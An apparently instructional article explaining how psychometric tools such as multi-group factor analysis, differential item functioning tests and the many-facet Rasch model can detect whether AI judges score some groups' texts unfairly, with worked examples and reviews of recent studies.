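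Researchers therefore also look at fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and 0 is the best value. Researchers commonly accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

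These indices can disagree with χ² and with each other. *Motivation to lead in Japan*, a study of a leadership questionnaire, compared students with employees and men with women:

| Comparison | Level | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and employees | Configural | 160.6 | 82 | 0.978 | 0.031 |
| | Metric | 182.8 | 90 | 0.974 | 0.032 |
| | Scalar | 215.2 | 98 | 0.967 | 0.035 |
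| Men and women | Configural | 233.9 | 82 | 0.960 | 0.043 |
| | Metric | 246.7 | 90 | 0.959 | 0.043 |
| | Scalar | 376.5 | 98 | 0.927 | 0.051 |

Between students and employees, χ² rises by 22.2 at the metric step and 32.4 at the scalar step. Both exceed the limit of 15.5 for eight degrees of freedom, so the χ² test rejects invariance at both steps, but the changes in CFI and RMSEA stay well within their limits. Between men and women, the metric step passes on every criterion. At the scalar step, the CFI falls by 0.032, more than three times the usual limit, while the RMSEA rises by 0.008 and passes. A developer who saw this second pattern in a judge's scores should treat the scalar step as failed, because the CFI also drops below 0.95, a common minimum for a single model.

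Cut-offs vary from study to study. The Japanese study allowed RMSEA to rise by 0.01, while *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allowed 0.015 and noted that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs. A developer should choose the cut-offs before looking at the results. It also helps to report the effect on the judge's scores, such as the false gap of 0.15, because a change in CFI does not show how many points a group loses.

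Psychological measures often fail invariance tests. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that only 4% of 929 comparisons in psychological studies came with an invariance test. When the researchers ran 174 tests themselves, 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. These figures come from questionnaires and experiments with people, so they don't predict how often AI judges will fail, but a developer should plan for possible failure. They also don't settle whether the criteria are too strict for a deployment decision.

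### Rubric scores are ordered categories

The model so far treats scores as continuous, but many rubrics allow only whole numbers from 1 to 5. If most of group A's answers are already good enough to get a 5, further improvement can't raise their scores, and the loadings look smaller in A than in B. The metric test could then fail even though the judge treats both groups alike.

The usual remedy is to model the continuous impression behind each score, as the graded response model does. A five-point criterion then has four thresholds in place of an intercept. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams*, a survey study, used this approach, testing for equal loadings first, then equal thresholds, then equal residual variances. Many programs estimate such models by weighted least squares, using correlations between the underlying impressions rather than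 between the raw scores.

The underlying impression has no natural unit, so the software must fix either its residual variance or its total variance at 1. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that a scale can be invariant under one choice but not the other, so a report should say which one the developer used. Sparse categories also cause problems. If the judge never gives group B a 1, the data contain no information about B's threshold between 1 and 2, and the developer may have to merge those two scores in both groups. The usual CFI and RMSEA cut-offs are also less trustworthy here because researchers developed them mainly for continuous scores.

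For a 100-point rubric whose scores spread widely, the linear model is probably good enough. For a yes-or-no checklist it isn't.

### Partial invariance and alignment

The groups can sometimes still be compared after the test fails. In the clarity example, three of the four intercepts are still equal, so the developer can let only the clarity intercept differ between the groups. This is called partial invariance. The estimate of B's average quality then returns to the correct value, zero. The ordinary average of the four scores still contains the false gap of 0.15, so the developer has to report the estimated θ instead or leave clarity out of the average.

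A widely used rule requires at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also more recent simulations in which it worked well under various conditions. Even so, two items are little to rely on in a four-criterion rubric. If accuracy and completeness suggest that the groups are equally good, while clarity and style suggest that group B is worse, the scores alone can't show which pair is right, but a reference measure could.

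Researchers often choose which constraints to release using modification indices, which estimate how much releasing each constraint would lower χ². If they keep releasing constraints until the model fits, the resulting model may reflect chance patterns in the sample, so the developer should check it on new texts.

Alignment automates the search and suits comparisons of many groups, such as a judge's scores in 20 languages. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses each group's mean and variance of θ so that as many of these parameters as possible match across groups. The choice of means and variances doesn't change how well the model fits.

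In the clarity example, setting B's mean to zero leaves one mismatched intercept. Setting it to −0.86 would make the clarity intercepts match but create mismatches on the other three criteria, so the alignment method sets the mean to zero.

Alignment assumes that the simplest explanation is the right one. If a judge unfairly marked B down by 0.45 points on accuracy, 0.40 on completeness and 0.35 on clarity, alignment would produce the simpler but incorrect explanation that B's answers are half a unit worse and the judge is lenient about their style. A rule of thumb in Leitgöb and colleagues' review is that alignment works if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ between groups, although it has also worked in some cases where half of them did.

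Bayesian approximate invariance works best when many parameters differ slightly between groups and the differences tend to cancel out. The developer allows loadings and intercepts to differ, but assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. Large or systematic differences distort the results, because the method pulls the deviant parameter towards the average and pushes the sound ones away from their true values. Partial invariance and alignment are better choices when a developer suspects that a judge penalizes one dialect heavily on one criterion.

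### Personality tests on language models

Researchers who apply factor analysis to language models have mainly studied them as test-takers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023; cited in some later papers as Dorner et al., 2023) tested whether personality questionnaires work the same way for models as for people.

The first experiment used 50 statements about personality, some phrased in opposite directions, and compared language models' answers with those of about a million people. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. To measure this, the researchers reversed the scores for the opposite statements, then subtracted the average of those reversed scores from the average for the direct statements. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score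 was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire designed to measure five personality traits. The researchers asked each of the three language models to answer it as 100 different personas. A five-trait factor model of the answers had a CFI of at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2, below the acceptable value of 0.95. Because no language model passed this first step, the researchers could not compare loadings or intercepts in a multi-group analysis.

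The five-trait model also fell short of 0.95 on human data, with a CFI of 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so the low figures for language models are not enough to show that they differ from people. The difference was clearer when the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts. The human CFI, averaged over the traits, rose from 0.79 to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell from 0.78 to 0.55. With an added factor for the tendency to agree, the fit for the human data was acceptable or very nearly so, but the software could not find a solution for any language model.

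Cronbach's alpha, a simpler statistic that measures how strongly the items in a scale correlate, would have hidden all this. Alpha was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2's answers, although the one-trait model fitted them very badly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, treats an alpha above the human value as a possible warning sign, because overly coherent answers inflate it. A strong halo effect could also give an AI judge a high alpha.

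Similar averages are weak evidence too. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* points out that a model that gives the same answer to every item can score near the middle of the scale once the reversed items are rescored. Human averages are also often near the middle, so the two profiles look alike even if the model's answers have nothing to do with personality.

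Fit was also poor for a questionnaire written for language models, so the choice of questionnaire may not fully explain the problem. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about behavior such as flattery, refusals and unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The analysis found five factors whose loadings were nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a similarity of at least 0.957 out of 1, but the CFI of the confirmatory model was only 0.528.

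Contreras regards poor fit as typical of broad personality factors and relies on the similarity of the loadings instead. Similar loadings are reasonable evidence of a stable structure, but without evidence about the intercepts they cannot support a comparison of means. The structure also depended partly on which models were included, since the similarity for the verbosity factor fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior, so even with a stable structure, the scores may not have measured what they appeared to measure.

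*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects this kind of test, arguing that invariance often fails between human populations too, and that treating it as a sign of a model's ability is "both trivial and irrelevant". This is a sound objection to using model fit to grade how human a language model is. It is much weaker when the goal is to compare scores between groups, because frequent failures among people are a reason to doubt those human comparisons too.

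*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, moves beyond personality. It treats 6,005 prompt formats as the groups and examines how five open-weight language models perform under each. It uses a statistical model related to item response theory, and it has to account for the fact that changing the prompt can alter both the difficulty of the task and the ability of the language model, a complication that is rare in human testing.

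### An untried use for AI judges

Multi-group factor analysis is well established, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have applied it to an AI judge's rubric scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* and Sachdeva and Boudol used Rasch models instead. Feuer and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha for each criterion and compared it across four judges. However, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that alpha depends partly on the texts in the sample, so it does not describe the judge alone.

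The closest precedent is *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which used exploratory factor analysis, a method that looks for structure in the scores without specifying one in advance. It analyzed 12,000 GPT-4o judgments of answers to Arena-Hard Auto's queries as a single group, using five criteria that the researchers chose themselves. Correctness, completeness and style had loadings of about 0.8 on a factor that the researchers named "quality". Conciseness loaded mostly on a separate factor. Safety belonged to none of the three factors, which together explained only 4% of its variance.

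If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model in which all five criteria measure one trait may fail the configural test before a developer compares any groups. Dropping safety and conciseness would leave three criteria, too few to test the structure. The three-factor solution is also shaky, since it uses 17 free parameters to explain 15 variances and covariances. The test would be more likely to work with a rubric that has several criteria for each trait.

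Standard multi-group factor analysis assumes that the groups are independent samples. This holds for essays by different students but not for matched texts, because the two versions of each answer share their content. For matched texts, the developer should use the version of the model that psychologists apply to people tested twice, which analyzes both sets of scores together and lets each criterion's residuals correlate across versions.

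## Finding the criteria that treat groups differently

When a rubric as a whole fails an invariance test, the developer still has to decide which criteria to keep, rewrite or drop. Analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) helps by checking, for each criterion, whether texts of equal quality get different scores depending on their group. Halpin explains in *Part 2* of a workshop on measurement that many analysts go straight to this step because the levels of invariance don't translate into decisions about single items.

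### The procedure

Analysts call one group the reference group and the other the focal group. The focal group is usually the one they suspect is at a disadvantage. They then work through five steps:

1. Match texts from the two groups on quality, for example by sorting them into levels.
2. Within each level, compare the two groups' scores on one criterion.
3. Flag the criterion if the gap is too large to be chance and large enough to matter.
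4. After testing every criterion, take the flagged ones out of the matching score and match the texts again.
5. Repeat the tests until the list of flagged criteria stops changing.

The developer can match on expert ratings or on the judge's own scores for the other criteria. Steps 4 and 5 matter only for the judge's own scores, which a biased criterion distorts. Suppose a judge unfairly fails many of the focal group's texts on clarity. If a focal text and a reference text have the same total number of passes, the focal text is probably better, because it had to pass another criterion to offset the unfair fail. The judge will then seem to favor the focal group on accuracy and completeness. Removing clarity from the matching score corrects this.

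Zwick (2012) reports in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that refinement improves detection when most of the DIF favors the same group, but can reduce it when some items favor one group and some the other. Zwick advises refining when the likely pattern is unknown.

People still have to decide whether a flagged criterion is biased. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US program of school tests, a committee of test developers and subject specialists reviews every flagged item. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, explain that DIF means the item also reflects a second trait, so reviewers should check whether that trait belongs to the construct. If it does, it may be reasonable to keep the item. For example, a criterion on correct terminology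 may disadvantage answers by non-specialists. That is acceptable if the rubric is supposed to measure technical accuracy, but not if it is supposed to measure how useful the answer is to a patient.

### Constant gaps and changing gaps

In uniform DIF, the gap between the groups is the same at every level of quality, while in non-uniform DIF it changes with quality and may reverse. Suppose a judge passes 20% of weak texts, 50% of average ones and 80% of good ones in the reference group, but 40%, 50% and 60% in the focal group. It is lenient with the focal group's weak texts and harsh with its good ones. If each group has equal numbers of texts at the three levels, both have an overall pass rate of 50%, so comparing overall pass rates or testing for a constant gap will miss the difference.

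In factor analysis, uniform DIF corresponds to a difference in intercepts and non-uniform DIF to a difference in loadings. A developer might correct uniform DIF by moving a threshold. With non-uniform DIF, a criterion may hardly separate good texts from bad ones in one group, and no single threshold can fix that.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The oldest of the common methods needs only a table of passes and fails. In this invented example, experts have sorted 300 texts into three levels of quality, and the judge has passed or failed each text on clarity:

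| Quality | Reference group, pass / fail | Focal group, pass / fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 30 | 12 / 38 | 2.11 |
| Middle | 35 / 15 | 27 / 23 | 1.99 |
| High | 46 / 4 | 42 / 8 | 2.19 |

The odds of a pass are the number of passes divided by the number of fails. At the middle level they are 35/15 in the reference group and 27/23 in the focal group, for a ratio of 1.99. The odds ratios at the three levels are nearly equal, so this is uniform DIF, even though the gap in pass rates is 16 percentage points at the low and middle levels and 8 at the high level, where nearly everything passes.

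The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into a common odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the reference group's passes and fails at one level, C and D are the focal group's passes and fails, and N is the number of texts at that level. Here the calculation is

α = (7.60 + 8.05 + 3.68) / (3.60 + 4.05 + 1.68) = 19.33 / 9.33 = 2.07

At equal quality, then, a reference text has about twice the odds of passing on clarity. To see whether chance could explain this, the developer counts the passes that the reference group would have if group made no difference. That number is 91, and the actual number is 101. The test statistic is

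χ² = (|101 − 91| − 0.5)² / 14.1 = 6.4

The 14.1 is the variance of the count, summed over the levels. χ² is above 3.84, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time, so the clarity criterion shows significant DIF.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organization, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.728 = −1.71

A negative delta means that the criterion is harder for the focal group. NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* sorts items into three categories by their delta. An item is in category A (no DIF) if its delta is not significantly different from 0 or is smaller than 1 in absolute value. It is in category C (strong DIF) if the absolute value of its delta is larger than 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in category B, which other users of the scale call moderate.

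The clarity criterion's absolute delta of 1.71 exceeds the 1.5 threshold for category C. But with a standard error of 0.65, it is only 1.1 standard errors above 1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. The criterion is therefore in category B. The 95% interval for delta runs from about −0.4 to −3.0, so the gap could be trivial or very large.

With four times as many texts in the same proportions, the standard error would halve and the same delta would be in category C, so the rating depends partly on how much data the developer collected. Zwick found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. Other researchers leave out the significance condition, and a delta of −1.71 is large by the cut-offs that Cichrová and colleagues list or those in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026). The stricter rule makes a developer less likely to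 rewrite a rubric because of noise, but it can also miss a biased criterion when the developer tests too few texts. A report should give the interval as well as the category.

The Mantel-Haenszel method is a good first choice because it is simple and assumes little about how scores depend on quality. NAEP's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* describes a version for ordered scores, which would suit a five-point rubric. If texts are matched on expert ratings, the method works even for a reward model or a classifier that returns a single number. Its main weakness is that it can miss non-uniform DIF, where the difference between groups changes with quality. In the example where the judge passed 40% of the focal group's weak texts and 60% of its good ones, with 50 texts per group at each level, the differences at the two levels cancel and the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

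### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. The developer models the probability p that a text passes a criterion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

Here θ is the matching score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. β₂ measures the gap between the groups, and β₃ measures how much that gap changes as quality rises. The developer fits a model with only θ, then adds G, then the interaction θG, and checks after each addition whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.

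With the three quality levels of the clarity example coded as −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is about −0.73, which corresponds to the same odds ratio as before, 2.07. Adding the group improves the fit by a χ² of 7.2, and adding the interaction barely improves it further. In the non-uniform example, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −0.98, so this method detects the group difference that Mantel-Haenszel missed.

For rubrics with several score levels, *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends ordinal logistic regression. This models the odds of a score of k or lower and assumes that the group changes those odds by the same factor for every k. A positive group coefficient therefore means lower scores, and a developer who overlooks this will report the bias in the wrong direction.

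Many researchers judge effect size by how much the group terms raise R², a measure of how well the model predicts the scores. A common rule, which Cichrová and colleagues trace to a 2001 simulation study, treats a rise of less than 0.035 in Nagelkerke's version of R² as negligible. The rise for the clarity criterion is about 0.025, which is negligible by this rule. The same 300 scores therefore show negligible, moderate or large DIF depending on the rule. Cichrová and colleagues ran simulations because of such inconsistencies and found that some common measures systematically understate DIF or depend strongly on the study's design. A developer can avoid much of the confusion by choosing a rule in advance and also reporting the gap in pass rates.

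The choice of rule also complicates a recent comparison of the two methods. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots compared with students of the same ability. Six chatbots each took a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam 20 times. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 of the 62 questions and logistic regression flagged 20.

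To check both methods, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and ran the methods again. Any flag in these runs is a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel wrongly flagged most of the questions, while logistic regression wrongly flagged none on the entrance exam, and they concluded that logistic regression is more reliable.

Zeinfeld and colleagues' own counts support this only weakly. Across all the placebo runs, Mantel-Haenszel raised a false alarm in about 3.4% of tests on the entrance exam and 2.5% on the chemistry test, less than the 5% that its significance level allows. Logistic regression did no better on chemistry, because it repeatedly flagged three questions that correlated poorly with the rest of the test. It raised no false alarms on the entrance exam, probably largely because the study set a high size threshold, a rise of 0.035 in McFadden's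 R², which tends to give smaller values than Nagelkerke's. With the study's thresholds, the group difference on the clarity criterion would count as large under Mantel-Haenszel but would not be flagged under logistic regression.

On all 20 questions that both methods flagged, they also gave opposite results for which group had the advantage. For example, students got one chemistry question right 92% of the time and chatbots 48%, but Mantel-Haenszel rated it as favoring the chatbots. A reversal this consistent looks like the result of swapped group labels in one analysis rather than a difference between the methods. The placebo check is still worth copying. A developer can replace the focal group with a random sample of reference texts, rerun the analysis and count the flags. The study also shows a problem with using model families as groups, because 20 runs of one chatbot provide much less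 information than 20 different students.

### Comparing item response curves

Both methods so far treat the matching score as if it were the trait itself. Item response models instead estimate θ from the pattern of scores and allow for the error in it. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the graded response model reduces to a single curve:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the only threshold, the point at which a text has an even chance of passing, and a is the discrimination. If b differs between the two groups, one curve lies to the right of the other and the DIF is uniform. If a differs, the curves cross and the DIF is non-uniform.

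Lord's test compares the estimates directly. For difficulty alone, it uses

z = (b_focal − b_reference) / √(var(b_focal) + var(b_reference))

If a criterion's difficulty is 0.5 in one group and 0 in the other, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, z is 2.4, which exceeds the usual cutoff of 1.96. Squaring z gives a χ² statistic with one degree of freedom, and the full version of Lord's χ² tests a and b together. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* uses this approach, estimating the parameters separately for each group of students and then linking them to a common scale.

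A likelihood ratio test compares two models of the whole rubric. The compact model gives every item the same parameters in both groups, and the augmented model lets one item's parameters differ. In the notation of *Scale length does matter*, the statistic is

G² = 2 ln L_A − 2 ln L_C

L_A and L_C are the likelihoods of the data under the augmented and compact models. If the item has no DIF, G² follows a χ² distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are freed parameters. The analyst repeats the test for each item.

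Halpin demonstrates this on eight questions about depression, comparing male and female respondents. Each question has one discrimination and three thresholds, so the test has four degrees of freedom and the limit is 9.5. Six questions had a G² of 7.4 or less, but "Go to their room and cry" had 31.4 and "feel restless and walk around" had 17.2. Female respondents had higher expected scores on both than male respondents at the same level of depression. When Halpin let these two questions differ between the groups, the estimated gender difference in depression also changed.

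Item response models suit rubrics with many criteria and ordered scores, and they express DIF and the real difference between the groups in the same units. They need more data and more assumptions. One assumption is that the criteria are related only through the trait, which isn't true if the judge's scores show a strong halo effect.

### Anchor items

Item response models need anchor items to put the groups on one scale. Suppose a developer has none and fits the model separately to each group, setting the average θ to 0 in both. Clarity is 0.6 units harder in the focal group, while accuracy, completeness and style are equally hard in both. Two explanations predict exactly the same scores. The groups may be equally good, with the judge too harsh on the focal group's clarity. Or the focal group's texts may be 0.6 units worse, with the judge fair on their clarity and too lenient on the other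 three criteria.

If the developer knows that the judge treats the groups alike on accuracy, accuracy can serve as an anchor item, and only the first explanation is possible. But establishing that requires a DIF test of accuracy, which needs its own anchor. Halpin calls this the "circular nature" of DIF, a phrase that goes back to the psychometrician William Angoff.

The usual workaround is purification. The analyst tests each item using all the others as anchors, removes the flagged items from the anchor set and tests again. In Halpin's example, the same two questions were still flagged on retesting, though their G² fell to 26.9 and 12.6. The result may be less stable when several items are biased. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that biased items can hide one another or make sound ones look biased. The p-values are also unreliable,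 because the analyst uses the same data to choose the anchors and run the tests. Another approach, the LASSO, penalizes every DIF effect in the model, which shrinks many to zero. It can find biased items accurately but has the same problem with p-values.

Chen, Li and colleagues propose a method that needs no known anchors. Among explanations that fit the scores equally well, it selects the one with the smallest total DIF, measured as the sum of the effects' absolute values. If the four criteria in the example have equal discrimination, the method selects a single effect of 0.6 on clarity over effects of 0.6 on each of the other three criteria. Unlike purification and the LASSO, it gives valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item. But it works only if enough items are free of DIF. Like alignment, it would treat an equal penalty on most of the criteria as a real difference in quality.

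*DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) also estimates the groups. That could help a developer who suspects that a judge scores some kind of text unfairly but has no labels for that text. The method gives no confidence intervals for the DIF effects, so it is better for finding criteria that may show DIF than for confirming that they do.

*Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, explains that matching on a test's own items can't reveal a bias that all of them share. Evidence from outside the judge, such as expert ratings or matched texts, is the safest basis for matching.

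In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had to choose anchors without such evidence. They treated about 100 language models as test-takers and two translated benchmarks as tests, and compared each language with English. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They traced the instability between languages to particular items, not to effects on a whole language.

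These anchors are plausible, but the researchers chose them for their stability in the same data they then tested. Items that shift together in one language could also keep their ranks and pass as stable. The flags therefore identify items that behave differently from the anchors, which may not be the items that translation damaged. Dhar and colleagues also tested only for shifts in difficulty, even though discrimination was much less consistent across languages. On MGSM, the benchmark of mathematics problems, an index of agreement across languages, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Their test may therefore have missed a good deal of non-uniform DIF.

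### Native language in automated speech scoring

*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of DIF analysis applied to a language model that scores people's work. The data came from an English test for US schoolchildren who speak another language at home. The sample was 15,000 students in grades 2–3 and 9–12, with ten native languages or language groups. Human raters had scored three spoken answers from each student, and the researchers trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to predict those scores from automatic transcripts.

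They matched students on their results in listening, reading and writing, so bias in the speaking scores could not contaminate the match. After dividing the students into ten levels, they compared each language group with native Spanish speakers:

z = Σ w_j(F_j − R_j) / SD

F_j and R_j are the average speaking scores of the focal and reference groups at level j, w_j is the share of focal students at that level, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores. By the convention they followed, a z between 0.17 and 0.25 is moderate and anything higher is strong.

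In grades 9–12, the average size of the gaps was 0.196 in the human scores and 0.025 larger in BERT's scores, a statistically significant but very small increase. Unexpectedly, nearly every other group did better on speaking than Spanish speakers with the same results elsewhere. In grades 2–3, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages did worse than matched Spanish speakers. For the older students, the gaps grew with answer length, and the gap in human scores was 0.184 larger for the longest answers than for the shortest.

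The 0.196 may not be bias, because some groups may speak English better than they read or write it. Matching on the other skills would then make a real advantage in speaking look like DIF. The 0.025 is better evidence about the model, because BERT and the human raters scored the same answers, so a real difference in speaking should appear in both sets of scores. But BERT was trained on the human scores, so its close agreement with them does not show that either set is fair. Kwako and colleagues also tested only for uniform DIF, so BERT could still have scored strong speakers from one group too low and weak speakers from that group too high.

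### Newer uses

Recent studies apply the same ideas to differences between judges, mainly in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol found that a language model's severity depended on the survey item in 30 of 90 model-item combinations. After purification, *LLM Judges as Raters* flagged 5 of 11 judges for shifts in severity between two collections of essays.

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, the 2026 dissertation that treats thousands of prompt formats as groups, extends DIF analysis to prompt effects. Its framework, PrismEval, estimates a main effect for each prompt feature, such as the order of the answer options, and then identifies items that still depart from the pattern. Testing every item in every format separately would be impractical and waste information. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some language models were more sensitive to it than others. Only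 a small set of tasks had difficulty shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

The dissertation applies this distinction to models that answer questions, but it would be useful for judges too. If new wording makes a judge stricter on every criterion, the developer can adjust the scores. If it changes the judge's strictness on only one criterion, that criterion is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting. For comparisons across many populations, such as 20 languages, the dissertation also offers a penalty that pools evidence about an item across groups. In simulations, the penalty recovered small effects in single groups that a standard LASSO missed.

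For a judge already in use, there is a published proposal but no results so far. *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a check for an AI grader whose scores help decide whether a student moves on to new material. The grader would score every answer without access to the student's group. A separate program would then add the group labels and compare the groups' scores on answers that human raters consider equally competent. The system would also test the grader on pairs of answers that show the same competence in different varieties of English. Synthetic evidence alone would not be enough to approve the grader.

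Keeping the labels from the grader is sensible, but the grader can still detect dialect in the answer itself. The proposal also rates DIF only when it harms the focal group. A grader that was too lenient with that group's weak answers would pass the DIF check, and students who had not mastered the material would move on without the help they needed.

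## Testing whether a judge is stricter with some groups

Factor analysis and DIF analysis of a judge's own scores can't detect a penalty that falls equally on every criterion. The developer can detect it by having other raters score the same texts. If they rate group B's texts as highly as group A's but the judge rates group B's lower, the judge is probably stricter with B. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning, and they usually test for it with the many-facet Rasch model.

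### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre introduced the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects a rating, such as the text, the criterion or the rater. Researchers use the model's equation to correct human labels, and it works for AI judges too. The equation is ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − D − C − F_k. The left side is the log-odds of a rating of k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ is the text's value on the construct being measured, D is the item's difficulty, C is the judge's severity and F_k is the threshold. All four are in logits, so they can offset one another. Suppose an essay has a θ of 1, D and F_k are both 0, and a judge is choosing between a 3 and a 4. A judge with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of choosing the 4, and a judge with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance.

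Training doesn't make human raters equally severe. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes fitted the model to the marks that 18 trained raters gave essays in a German language exam. The most and least severe raters were 4.64 logits apart, so the least severe rater's odds of giving an essay the higher of two neighboring marks were about 100 times the most severe rater's.

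The basic model assumes that a judge is equally severe with every text, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic when raters are biased. To test the assumption for particular groups, the analyst adds a judge-by-group term, B:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − D − C − F_k − B

B is how much more severe a judge is towards one group than it is overall. Raising e to the power of B turns it into an odds ratio. If B is 0.4, the odds ratio is 1.49, so the judge's odds of giving that group the higher of two neighboring ratings are the odds expected from its overall severity, divided by 1.49. A B of −0.4 gives an odds ratio of 0.67, which means the odds are 1.49 times higher than expected.

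Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, part of the manual for the Facets software, explains how the program estimates this term. Facets first fits the model without B and fixes those values. It then adds up the residuals, the differences between actual and expected ratings, for one judge and one group. Suppose the model gives a judge a 50% chance of passing each of 100 texts from a group, but the judge passes only 40. The residuals sum to −10. Dividing by the statistical information, which is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, gives −0.4 logits, so the judge is about 0.4 logits stricter with this group than usual. Some reports use a positive number for extra severity and others for extra leniency, so the sign is easy to misread.

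The test can only find differences between a judge and whatever sets θ. Eckes checked whether the 18 raters treated men and women differently, which was possible because the candidates' full names were on the essays. No rater had a significant term for either sex. Women scored 0.66 logits higher overall, and Eckes took this as a real difference because earlier research had found that women write slightly better on average. But if all 18 raters had favored women equally, the results would have looked the same. In the earlier research, the advantage in essay writing was also only 0.09 standard deviations, which can't be compared directly with a gap in logits.

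A panel of AI judges has the same weakness, because the judges often share errors. A scale set by human raters avoids this problem, although it includes any bias the raters share.

### Nine language models rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol used a human scale of this kind from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues built the corpus from 50,070 comments on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and described it in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). They had 11,143 US crowdworkers answer the ten survey items about these comments in 2019. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set, and this overlap let Kennedy and colleagues separate how severely the workers rated from how hateful the comments were.

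Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same items to nine language models. Four were closed (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five had open weights (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5). They fixed each comment's θ and each item's difficulty at the values from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. In this study, a severe judge requires more evidence to classify a comment as hateful, so it flags fewer comments.

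On 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, all nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they flagged content more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the humans, with a severity of −0.18. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about 2.1 times those of a human rater with a severity of zero. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index, so more capable models tended to flag less.

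A model's severity depends partly on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting the one on genocide first, most models became more severe. The change was significant for the four least capable models, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. Developers comparing groups should therefore use the same question order for every group.

To test for differences between groups, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments, each of which had at least four human raters, with at least 75% of them agreeing on a single target. Nine models and 14 target identities gave 126 judge-by-group terms, and 82 were significant. The directions for four of the groups were:

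| Comments about | Odds ratios | Compared with the models' overall severity |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Below 1 for all nine models | They flagged these comments more readily |
| Jews | Below 1 for most models | Most flagged these comments more readily |
| Gay people | Generally above 1 | They generally flagged these comments less readily |
| Black people | Generally above 1 for more capable models, below 1 for all less capable ones | More capable models generally flagged less readily, less capable ones more readily |

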